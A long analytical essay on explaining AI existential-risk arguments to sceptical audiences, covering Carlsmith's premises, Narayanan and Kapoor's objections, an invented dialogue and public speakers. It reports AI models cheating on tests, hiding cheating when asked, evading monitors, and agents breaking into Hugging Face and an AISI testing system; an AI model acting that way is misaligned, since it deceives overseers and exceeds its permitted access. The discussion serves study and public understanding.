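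The researcher should repeat the questions several weeks later, without showing the film again. In Hovland and Weiss's study, credible sources lost their persuasive advantage within a month, and a trusted speaker on AI might too. A participant who can still explain the argument but has forgotten the speaker's name has gained more than one who remembers only that a likeable person was worried.

These trials need many people because the effects are likely to be small. The following formula gives the approximate number for each group:

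people per group = 15.7 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference the researcher wants to detect, and *p* is the average of the two groups' results. The 15.7 is based on two common choices, a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* if it exists (80% power). Suppose half the people who watch the executive can explain the argument, and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 55% among those who watch the safety representative. Then *p* is 0.525 and *d* is 0.05, so each group needs about 1,570 people. Detecting a rise to 60% would take only about 390 per group, and a rise to 70% about 95.

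Most existing tests are small by this standard. If each person in the British trial read one of the 11 arguments, then each argument had about 315 readers, enough to detect a difference of roughly 11 points or more between two arguments. Field's test on AI experts was far smaller.

If a third of participants miss the follow-up, each group has to start with more people, about 2,350. Testing whether the safety representative's advantage is five points larger when the script opens with jobs than when it opens with extinction requires four groups of about 3,140, because both of the differences being compared are uncertain.

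Testing live talks takes even more people, because everyone at a meeting hears the same questions and jokes. If a computer assigns whole meetings to one speaker or the other, the researcher should multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of people at each meeting and *r* measures how much more alike their answers are than those of people from different meetings. With 40 people at a meeting and an *r* of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.95. Detecting the rise from 50% to 55% would take about 4,600 people, or 116 meetings, for each speaker.

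A union branch with 40 members is too small to do any of this. If it split them into two groups of 20, it could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 50% in one group and 90% in the other. The organiser would learn more by asking five or six members the next day to explain the argument in their own words, and noting where they get stuck.

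## Explaining the argument one step at a time

Anyone who wants to mark people's explanations of AI risk against a list of the main steps needs the list first. This version has five:

1. AI may come to exceed people at most of the work that matters.
2. Such systems will act towards goals.
3. Those goals may not be the ones people intended.
4. People may be unable to correct or stop the systems.
5. The result could be permanent.

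The five steps loosely adapt the six premises in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, who worked on existential risk at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, gave each premise a probability so that people could say exactly where they disagreed. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, and all of them concern the period up to 2070.

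| Step | Carlsmith's nearest premise | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ability | People can build, at an affordable cost, AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% |
| 2. Goals | There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| 3. Unintended goals | Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Failure to stop it | Some systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
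| 5. Permanence | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these give about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The main opposing account comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but they think people can stay in control of it. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan says, "We're not AI skeptics." He and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities will probably keep growing, but doubt that people have to let its power grow at the same rate.

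### AI may come to exceed people at most of the work that matters

People control so much of the world because they can plan, learn and cooperate better than other animals, and the human brain is unlikely to be the best possible device for doing this. Carlsmith notes that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, about ten million times slower than a modern chip's clock, and that a brain has to fit inside a skull. His argument is about AI that can do the kinds of work that bring power, such as science, engineering, business strategy, hacking and persuasion, even if it can't fold a shirt.

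Speakers often add that chimpanzees now depend on humans, the cleverer species, for their survival. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. He points out that chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but never controlled what happened to them. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

For evidence from 2026, a speaker can use the Remote Labor Index, in which the Center for AI Safety gives AI agents the kind of jobs people advertise on freelance websites. In 2025 the best agent did acceptable work 2.5% of the time. A year later the best agents did so about a fifth of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The index shows rapid improvement, but not that AI has overtaken freelancers.

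Some listeners will say AI is only autocomplete. This is partly right, because developers begin by training a language model to predict the next piece of text. But they then reward it for results that a computer can check, such as a program that runs. "Autocomplete" also describes how a system works, not how much it can do. To predict the next line of a correct proof, a system has to get the mathematics right. AI systems have solved problems that had been open for decades, and they can't have copied the answers, because nobody had written them down.

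The speaker may do better to suggest that the listener try a current agent on their own work. A job they have already finished is best, since they know what a good answer looks like and how long it took. A bookkeeper could remove the clients' names from an old set of accounts and ask the agent to find the errors. The listener should use one of the strongest models available, because someone whose opinion dates from a free chatbot in 2024 is judging a much weaker system. If the agent fails, as it may well do, the speaker should accept that as evidence too and ask whether it failed in the way the listener expected.

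Narayanan and Kapoor have a more serious objection. They think AI should be compared with people who are using AI, and that on most tasks AI alone will not do meaningfully better than they do. They accept that chess is an exception, since a human partner now adds almost nothing to a chess program, but they expect little other important work to become like chess. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The experiments in which chatbots changed people's political opinions don't test the prediction about persuasion, because the participants gave up nothing by changing their opinions.

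In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan adds that the large effects of AI will take decades, because so much has to go right between an improvement in AI and a change in the economy. One reply is that a system can be dangerous before customers adopt it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. Narayanan also says that his account holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that rapidly improves itself, so both sides need to know how likely that is. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response from 2026, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but explaining why the essay is popular doesn't answer its argument, just as calling AI risk hype doesn't answer Carlsmith's.

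### Such systems will act towards goals

In this argument, a system acts towards a goal if it plans how to bring something about and tries another way when the first one fails. It doesn't need feelings or consciousness. A chess program doesn't want to win, but if its opponent blocks one attack, it looks for another. Companies have a strong incentive to build systems like this because customers would rather hand over a whole job than give instructions for every step.

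The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw an extreme case by accident. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because staff had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote a program, ran it on an outside internet service and used it to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but the institute says it could have worked against less secure systems.

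Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, objects to describing such systems as having aims of their own. In The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, she argues that software's only purposes are those that follow from its developers' specifications, incentives and tests. When it deceives someone, she says, that shows the developer's precautions were inadequate. The natural remedy for an agent that "chose" to break in is more research on its goals, whereas the remedies for a company's failure to contain it include compulsory testing and legal liability. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) adds that investigators who concentrate on "rogue" agents may end up helping the company defend itself.

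A speaker can accept nearly all of this. Someone who leaves a guard dog behind a broken fence is responsible for what it does, and the neighbours still need to know that it will look for a gap. The same is true of an AI system, whatever we decide about its purposes. So it is better to say "The company built a system that kept looking for a way in, and didn't contain it" than to say that the AI "went rogue". This wording also suits listeners who distrust AI companies, because it blames the people who made the decisions.

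Carlsmith's own main doubt about this step was that collections of specialised programs might do most jobs just as well. That is now less likely to describe the industry, since companies are competing to sell agents.

### The goals may not be the intended ones

Developers can't write "be honest and helpful" directly into a language model, so they reward behaviour they can measure, and training strengthens whatever produced the reward. If a shortcut scores as well as honest work, training can strengthen the shortcut. A well-known example, which Narayanan and Kapoor also mention, is a program trained on a boat-racing game. It learned to circle one area, hitting the same targets repeatedly for points, and never finished the race.

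Listeners sometimes reply that a really intelligent system would understand what we meant. It probably would, but it could understand our intention without acting on it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that cheated on tasks even though they showed they knew users wouldn't want this, and rejected cheating when asked about it. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI trained to lose at chess, which would get better at losing if it were made more intelligent.

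In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI for safety and security, published figures on how often AI agents cheat. It tested models in 25 scenarios where they could get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan says it pays for these tests itself and controls the findings, though it also develops safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

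The rates depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, which the Center for AI Safety released two months earlier, Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate of any model, but it was still 11%. Even a low rate can make cheating likely over many chances. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan says that agents get chances to cheat many times a day. If an agent cheats on 0.8% of them, independently each time, the probability that it cheats at least once in 100 chances is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%.

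Cheating on a task is still a very long way from taking over. An agent that copies the answers has what it needs once the task is over, and has no reason to resist anyone afterwards. To take over, a system would need a goal that lasted much longer and the ability to hide its plans for months while gaining control of enough computers or money to survive being found out. Gray Swan's cheating test measures none of this. Some cheating may not be deceptive. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive, and found that models often described what they did as allowed, perhaps because they misunderstood the rules.

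The figures do support a smaller claim, that developers who want a system to do a job honestly still can't rely on getting one. They also give some grounds for optimism. The differences between companies suggest that better training helps, and AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more. But Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training can also teach models to evade the monitors that watch for cheating. If so, some of the improvement in the figures might come from models getting better at avoiding detection.

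Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that further research might show the true risk is zero. Their main reason is the way organisations adopt technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important.

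This argument is strong for faults that show up in testing, but weaker if a system can tell when people are testing it and behaves well until they stop. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore considers separately whether AI systems will know if they are in training or in real use. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI models already show some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine the inside of a system as well as its behaviour. A listener who doubts this step also has some support from Carlsmith, who gave the premise only a 40% probability, partly because training strongly against any visible attempt to gain power might be quite effective.

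### People may be unable to correct or stop them

Carlsmith contrasts losing control of a capable AI with a nuclear meltdown. Contamination from a reactor is hard to clean up, but it doesn't work against the people cleaning, as an AI might. The AI might resist because staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal. A speaker can explain this without using the term "instrumental convergence".

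People also have to know when to intervene, and asking the AI, the simplest method, doesn't work well. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious, they did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading the notes that models write while working didn't reliably reveal cheating either, because the notes often didn't mention it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did raise concerns in its notes about forbidden actions, then carried them out anyway.

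The same research is good evidence for the other side, because AISI caught the cheating. It used another AI model to review everything the first one had done, and people checked the results. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are many such methods between trusting an AI completely and having a person approve its every action. Engineers can give a system access only to what it needs for the job, make its actions reversible, or install the software equivalent of a circuit breaker. A very capable AI with very little access would have few ways to do harm.

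They also think that companies will pay for these controls, because carelessness is bad for business. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, the most cautious company, came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media turned out differently. People can see who caused a car crash, but researchers still disagree about what recommendation algorithms do to people, so social media companies had less reason to be careful. It isn't obvious whether AI agents will be more like self-driving cars or social media, because people would notice a visible break-in but could easily miss an agent quietly faking its results.

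The incidents of 2026 have brought the two sides closer. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter in September, argues that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in and that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. But it also says that controlling AI agents "is not a solved problem", and that people will be able to control more capable ones only with enough investment. It is cautiously optimistic that this will happen. Someone who worries about existential risk can agree with all of this except the optimism, so the remaining disagreement is largely about whether companies and governments will do the work in time.

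### The result could be permanent

Humanity has recovered from wars, plagues and famines. Losing control to AI might be different because systems that had gained power for some long-term purpose would still have a reason to keep it while people tried to recover. Carlsmith also imagines a system that has copied itself so many times that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet.

No event in 2026 shows that this would happen, and a speaker should say so. People regained control after the break-in at Hugging Face, and AISI's security held. The most relevant evidence is about how quickly people respond. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI-driven attack had breached its systems, and OpenAI said publicly five days later that its own models were responsible. By September, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing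 control*, OpenAI had disclosed six further cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour. The five-day delay did no lasting harm in this case, but whether five days would be fast enough with a much more capable system is a matter of judgement.

The natural objection is that smaller disasters would come first and people would learn from them. Carlsmith took this seriously. He thought it more likely than not that people would avoid losing control completely, even if AI had already done $1 trillion of damage by seeking power. That figure, the threshold in his premise about damage, is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. One estimate he cites puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone at $16 trillion.

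The reply is that noticing a problem doesn't solve it. If nobody knows how to make capable systems safe, and careful companies lose business to careless ones, accidents could keep getting worse even though everyone can see them. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose emergency powers over AI and would prepare by making society more resilient, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks. But they acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

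### Why the doubted step deserves the time

A speaker with 20 minutes can't explain all of this, and usually shouldn't try. Suppose a listener thinks four of the steps are each 90% likely, assuming the earlier ones are true, but gives the remaining one only 20%.

| What the speaker achieves | Calculation | Belief in the whole argument |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.9⁴ × 0.2 | 13% |
| The doubted step rises to 60% | 0.9⁴ × 0.6 | 39% |
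| The other four steps become certain | 1⁴ × 0.2 | 20% |

Until the listener changes their mind about the step they doubt, they can't rationally give the whole argument a probability above 20%. Even if an impressive demonstration of what AI can do, which many speakers would choose to begin with, made this listener certain of the step about ability, their probability for the whole argument would rise only from 13% to 15%.

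Carlsmith's figures show the same thing. If someone now considers his first two premises certain, because companies are racing to build capable agents, but keeps his other numbers, their estimate of the risk rises from 5% to only about 10%.

The speaker also has the most to learn from the step the listener doubts. A speaker who gives each of the five steps a 90% chance of being true gives the whole argument about 59%. If the listener raises a good objection and the speaker lowers one step to 20%, the speaker's estimate for the whole argument falls to about 13%.

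It would be a mistake to take the percentages very seriously, partly because the steps are not independent. Suppose two of them depend on whether researchers learn to understand what happens inside AI systems. If they do, there is a 20% chance that the goals go wrong and a 20% chance that people can't stop the system. If they don't, both chances are 80%. If researchers are equally likely to succeed or fail, the chance of both steps happening is the average of 0.2 × 0.2 and 0.8 × 0.8, which is 34%. Each step has a 50% chance overall, so multiplying those chances would wrongly give 25%. A speaker can avoid this mistake by asking, "Suppose the goals did go wrong. How likely is it then that people couldn't stop the system?" Here the answer is 68%, and multiplying that by the 50% chance that the goals go wrong gives 34%.

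The number of steps also affects the final probability. People are often reluctant to assign any claim a probability above 90%. Someone who gives every step 90% ends up 59% confident in a five-step argument, but only 35% confident if the same argument is split into ten. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admits he was used to his earlier numbers by then. He also warns that a shorter list can hide how many separate things have to happen.

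A low result for this argument doesn't mean that AI is safe, because the argument, like Carlsmith's version, leaves out misuse and the gradual handover of decisions to AI. When Carlsmith put low and high guesses into his own premises, his estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, calling such probabilities "too unreliable to inform policy" in the title of a 2024 essay listed in AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance*. A speaker can agree with them and still use the arithmetic privately to decide what to talk about.

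### A nurse and a sceptical colleague

In this invented conversation, a nurse who worries about AI is on a night shift in a hospital. Her colleague has just read a headline about it and says that people are getting hysterical.

"What do you think they've got wrong?" she asks.

"It's a computer. If it starts doing something mad, you switch it off."

She checks that she has understood him. "So it might get very clever, and it might even go wrong, but somebody would stop it in time?" He says, "Yes, obviously."

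"You're right about what's happened so far," she says. "When these systems have misbehaved, people have stopped them. And if our records system went down tonight, we'd manage on paper." Then she explains the one step he doubts. "But somebody has to notice the problem first. If a drip pump jams, the alarm goes off, and the pump does nothing to silence it. Companies reward AI for passing checks, so it can learn to pass them without doing the job. Government testers in Britain caught AI models cheating like that, and the models often didn't admit it when asked. It was only a test, and they did get caught. I worry about a much cleverer one that looks fine until we can't run the hospital without it."

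He doesn't reply, so she asks, "How would you explain that to someone at home?"

"It doesn't want to die."

"I explained that badly. Forget what it wants. How would anyone know it was time to switch it off?"

He thinks about it. "You can only switch it off if you can tell it's gone wrong, and it might have learned to look all right. But you wouldn't just ask it, would you? You'd have other checks."

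"You would, and some people who study this for a living think those checks will be enough. I'm not so sure." A patient's buzzer goes off, and she ends the conversation.

He still thinks people would cope, but he can now state the argument fairly and give a good reason for doubting it, so the explanation has succeeded. She only found out that he hadn't followed it at first because she asked him to put it in his own words.

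She didn't mention extinction, company executives or percentages, and she didn't try to show that AI will become clever enough for her argument to matter. He had granted that for the sake of argument, and may later change his mind. If he had answered her first question by saying that the companies were trying to sell something, she would have had to talk about their motives instead.

### What the published guides advise

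The Center for AI Safety's guide *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends starting from shared values, avoiding jargon, pointing to real incidents, listening first and offering some hope. The nurse follows most of this. But the guide reduces the core idea to two sentences, that many experts expect AI far more powerful than people soon, and that we may well be unable to control it. Her colleague's question is about the step from the first to the second. The guide also suggests that worries about unemployment are often really about losing control of one's life, and can lead into the subject of AI taking power from humanity, but someone worried about paying the rent may not see it that way.

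*Talking to friends and the public*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns on AI risk, also recommends listening and admitting uncertainty. For sceptical listeners, it suggests "bridging", which means acknowledging their point and then moving to a prepared message. Its sample reply is that the chief executives of AI companies are themselves worried. This is a particularly bad answer for someone who thinks the warnings are marketing, because it relies on the very people they suspect of doing the marketing. Bridging also moves the conversation away from the listener's doubt, whereas the nurse spent all her time on it.

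Two posts on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people worry about AI, draw on their authors' own conversations. *How to be convincing when talking to people about existential threat* advises readers to work out what the other person is missing, watch them closely and tell them only what they want to learn. It also insists on honesty, including about one's own uncertainty. Its weakness is telling readers to assume that a doubter lacks some fact or hasn't made some inference. A nurse who assumed that would have treated her colleague's remark about other checks as a gap to fill, though it is Narayanan and Kapoor's main point.

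*Simpler explanations of AGI risk*, which dates from the time of GPT-4, warns against arguing, sounding condescending or trying to get agreement on the spot. The nurse follows this advice when she stops before her colleague agrees. But the piece also tells speakers not to get dragged into details, such as what "smarter" means. If the listener doubts that step, the speaker most needs to answer that question.

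None of the four guides cites a test of its advice. The table gives the closest evidence from the persuasion and communication research described in earlier sections.

| Advice | Who gives it | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Quote the heads of AI companies | ControlAI | Liberals in Engagious' focus groups found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not |
| Point to real incidents | Center for AI Safety, ControlAI | The same firm's later groups responded strongly to the Hugging Face story, but other parts of the script had changed too |
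| Listen first | All except *Simpler explanations of AGI risk* | Canvassers who listened and swapped stories slightly improved attitudes to immigrants, but an AI that mainly asked questions often persuaded people least |
| Don't seek agreement on the spot | *Simpler explanations of AGI risk* | No direct test |
| Ask the listener to explain it back | None of the four | Speakers and listeners both overestimate how much the listener has understood |

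The nurse's method as a whole is also untested. Of its parts, asking him to explain the point back has the strongest evidence. She chose to explain only one step based on arithmetic that shows where changing his mind would matter most. The arithmetic doesn't show whether an explanation at three in the morning can change it.

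## Speakers who addressed doubtful audiences, and how they were received

In 2025 and 2026, several well-known people warned about AI in front of audiences that already trusted them for other reasons. They included a Dutch historian, a conservative psychologist, an American senator and the Pope. Nobody seems to have surveyed their listeners before and after, so most of the evidence of how they were received comes from published replies. People who write replies usually have strong opinions already, so their complaints are a good guide to what a speaker will have to answer, but not to how many people the speaker will persuade.

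### Rutger Bregman and the left

Many left-wing writers doubt that AI is as powerful as its makers say. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (2026) collected examples. The Nation compared AI's knowledge to a calculator's, and the novelist and technology activist Cory Doctorow called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". Doctorow worries mainly about work. Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) explains his term "reverse centaur", for a worker whom a machine controls rather than helps, and reports that he wants to pop the AI bubble and salvage what is useful. Scherer's *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* also treats the danger as financial.

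Rutger Bregman was unusually likely to get a hearing from these readers. His book *Utopia for Realists* argued for a universal basic income and a 15-hour working week, and he became famous for telling the rich at Davos to pay their taxes. In 2025 he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, whose earlier speakers include Bertrand Russell and Robert Oppenheimer, according to Stanford's Corporations and Society Initiative.

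Bregman's *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, an essay and video that came out by early June 2026, accused his own side of denial. He wrote "we" throughout and concluded that "The deniers are us." He compared AI's critics to climate deniers, who first said the planet wasn't warming, then that people weren't causing it, then that it wouldn't be so bad, and finally that fixing it would cost too much. He thought the critics had retreated in the same way, from "it only imitates" to "it can't reason" to "no serious business uses it" to "it's a bubble".

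Bregman expected readers to object that frightening stories help to sell AI. He agreed, but pointed them to independent academics who owned no shares and were also predicting earlier dates than before. This was the right kind of evidence for an audience that distrusts executives, but he named none of these academics. The forecast he had just quoted, a 60% chance that by 2028 AI would be building more powerful AI by itself, came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The essay's most vivid example was David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who was shaken when a chatbot explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment and how to release it. Relman is an academic, but an AI company had hired him to test the chatbot.

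Bregman chose dangers that suited his readers. Besides biological weapons and cyberattacks, he described what the researchers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the intelligence curse. In Bregman's account, rulers granted rights because they needed people's taxes, labour and military service. Governments that live on oil money need these less and often become less democratic. Whoever owns machines that do most of the work might not need the public either. Readers who care about inequality can follow this argument without a technical background. But it is about how a few people could take power from everyone else, and Bregman says little in the essay about AI escaping human control.

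Bregman also opposed a moratorium. If California stopped building data centres, he argued, companies would build them in Texas, and if Texas stopped, in Abu Dhabi. He wanted more AI expertise inside governments, international treaties and a large building programme in Europe. He called refusing to engage "the left's version of climate denial", but that mixes a dispute about evidence with one about policy. Someone can accept everything Bregman says about AI's abilities and still want to halt its development. Nor does comparing AI with climate change settle the policy question. *In Praise of the Typewriter* (Common Dreams, November 2026) makes the same comparison but concludes that nobody needs superintelligence for now. Another progressive, Lewis (2026), wants to "hit the brakes" in *I have always seen myself as ‘progressive’*.

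Two of the essay's factual claims are partly right. The first is that AI's capabilities are doubling every three months. Bregman bases this on METR's measurements of the length of coding task AI can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need. He gives 30 seconds for 2022, 4 minutes for 2023, 40 minutes for 2024 and 6 hours for 2025. Those figures grow eight- to tenfold a year, which means doubling every 3.6 to 4 months. Doubling every three months would mean 16-fold growth a year. METR's figure is also the length of task at which a model succeeds about half the time, so it doesn't measure capabilities in general or show that the model is reliable on such tasks.

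The second claim is that 95% of companies' AI trials fail, for which critics cite a study by MIT researchers. Bregman replies that the 95% includes the 80% of companies that never ran a trial. On his numbers, 20 out of 100 companies tried AI and five of those succeeded, a success rate of 25%. His correction is fair, but he goes too far in saying that the headline "got it backwards", because 15 of the 20 still hadn't succeeded within six months.

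His main accusation, that AI denial is a left-wing problem, fits some writers on the left but not left-wing voters. In the YouGov polling described earlier, liberals were more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity.

Some readers welcomed the essay. One said they had been waiting for "someone with reach to write" it, but that they felt frozen and didn't know what to do. Another reader said that a language model doesn't think, and told people to listen to someone who understood the subject, such as Demis Hassabis. But Hassabis had signed the 2023 extinction statement. The Scottish writer Kane generally shared Bregman's position but accepted that opposing data centres could buy time for a better labour movement.

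Louwrentius (2026), in *I Think Rutger Bregman & the School for Moral Ambition*, recalled cheering when Bregman spoke at Davos, but in the rest of the post's title called him and the organisation he co-founded "Full of Shit". Left-wing writers had already reacted badly to Transformer's article, which made a complaint about the left similar to Bregman's. Aftermath argued that AI often failed to count the letters in "strawberry" and rejected the idea that conservatives were ahead on technology.

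In November, Bregman tried a more personal approach in *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026). He admitted that he had agreed with critics who called AI a con, laughed about "strawberry", and thought young researchers working on rogue AI were wasting their talent. He then compared forecasting records. The engineer Dan Luu had checked 26 predictions by Ed Zitron, a prominent sceptic, and found 25 wrong. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had no job in the industry at the time, predicted in 2021 that by 2026 hundreds of millions of people would be talking to chatbots and AI agents would be browsing the web.

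Admitting an earlier mistake probably makes Bregman easier to believe, and the comparison is a fair answer to anyone who says that AI has stopped improving. But he picked one of the worst forecasting records among sceptics and one of the best on the other side. Good forecasts of what AI can do also support only the first step of the argument for existential risk, and are little evidence of whether people could stop a system that went wrong. Bregman adds that events are running five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI kills most of humanity. That figure comes from the organisation that wrote the scenario, which Kokotajlo leads.

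In *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, Foster (2026) replied from the left that Bregman's remedies didn't match his alarm. In the video version, Bregman warned that AI might kill everyone within five years, then told viewers to call their representatives, protest, donate to AI safety organisations and talk to people. Foster found this "ludicrous", and contrasted it with the anarchists who took up arms against fascism in the Spanish Civil War. Ordinary politics can still be the best way to reduce an extreme danger, but Bregman's viewers needed to hear why. Without that explanation, some listeners may think the speaker is insincere, and others may wonder whether violence is justified.

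### Geoffrey Miller among national conservatives

In September 2025 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller spoke at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. About 1,200 people had registered, including staff from the Trump administration, and by Miller's account most identified as Christian. He introduced himself as a conservative, a patriot and a parent, and joked that universities still had four or five such people. He had worked on neural networks as a graduate student.

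Miller argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far cleverer than all of humanity, would ruin five things conservatives care about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He spent only a few minutes on survival, because he had found that many people considered extinction too speculative or distant to worry about. He spent the rest of the talk on the industry's best case, in which humanity survives. Even then, he said, AI tutors would teach children the values of San Francisco, permanent unemployment would make every family depend on welfare, artificial companions would replace husbands and wives, and developers would worship a false god. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take jobs and never assimilate. He wanted a worldwide ban, enforced by treaties, and a campaign to brand anyone building superintelligence as evil.

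This approach avoids a long argument about whether extinction is likely. But four of the five parts give reasons to dislike superintelligence even if people stay in control of it, so a listener could agree with nearly all the talk and still be unable to explain why anyone expects to lose control.

According to Miller, the audience asked many good questions, and conservative media followed up, including Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*. The sharpest criticism came from readers of a website popular with people who worry about AI, where he posted the text of his talk. One reader was happy for anyone to warn anyone about AI, but thought it "a bit disrespectful and manipulative" for Miller to talk as if he shared the audience's fear of atheism and genetic engineering if he didn't.

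Miller replied that he had considered himself an atheist for decades and was now an agnostic, because we might be living in a simulation whose programmers would be much like gods. He opposed replacing humanity with machines, but not modest genetic selection. He also thought many atheists in AI safety were too dismissive of religion to reach religious people.

That answers part of the objection. Miller really is a conservative and a father, and he seems to mean what he says about replacing humanity. But he had asked the audience to treat AI developers as "apostates to our faith" when he did not share that faith. He could have said, "I'm not a believer, but if you are, you have a reason to object to people who talk about building a god." This would have kept the argument while being open about his own beliefs.

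His account can't show whether anyone changed their mind, and the people most likely to approach a speaker afterwards are those who liked the talk. It also can't show how the talk affected everyone else who watched it. The conference put the video online, where the passage on immigration could reach people who would have agreed with Miller about AI but wouldn't join a campaign that talked about immigrants that way.

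### Bernie Sanders

Senator Bernie Sanders has spent decades attacking billionaires and their influence over government, and his supporters trust him on that subject. In February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. Transformer thought it no accident that he was among the first in Washington to take an interest, because preventing superintelligence would mean restraining very rich people whom voters can't remove. That month it also described him as standing apart from the rest of the left on AI. In *The Critics are Right*, the progressive author Bracy ranks him first among the left's storytellers on AI, and complains that others use terms such as "surveillance capitalism" that have little emotional meaning for most people.

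In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, warned that superintelligence was arriving. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Sanders responded by citing Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%, and by saying that leading scientists feared AI could become "independent of human control". Sanders was therefore passing on the argument's central claim, not just a similar worry about jobs, but he relied on the scientists' authority rather than their reasons. In the informal poll described earlier, the argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising people's estimates of the risk.

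On the same day, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But the left remained divided. In September the left-wing outlet Zeteo had published an essay by Soares, followed the next day by a sceptical reply from Marx. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* compared the warnings to the plot of a science fiction film and told readers not to assume that the industry was a trustworthy narrator. By publishing both essays, Zeteo gave its readers the warning without asking them to trust either writer.

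A politician who takes up a cause can make the other party dislike it. In the YouGov polls, a wide gap in concern about AI opened between liberals and conservatives after 2023, because concern rose among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. If Sanders had driven many conservatives away from the cause, their concern should have fallen, unless something else was raising it. The polls can't separate his influence from the effects of ChatGPT's spread, three years of news, or President Trump, who in September called the warnings a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", according to Links' *The silent bomb*.

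### A pope and a popular historian

Within days of his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. He connected his choice of name with Leo XIII, who had written about workers' rights during the Industrial Revolution. By June 2026, according to Salon, he was warning of "new forms of slavery". Catholics have reason to listen to a pope on work and dignity, which the Church has taught about for more than a century, but his office gives him no special knowledge of how companies train AI.

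The Pope also has little authority outside the Church. Salon mentioned his warning in passing as one of his "hot takes". His remarks were about how people treat one another, so they aren't evidence of how Catholics would respond to the argument about losing control of AI. A priest could fairly use them to introduce the subject, but not to suggest that the Pope had predicted extinction.

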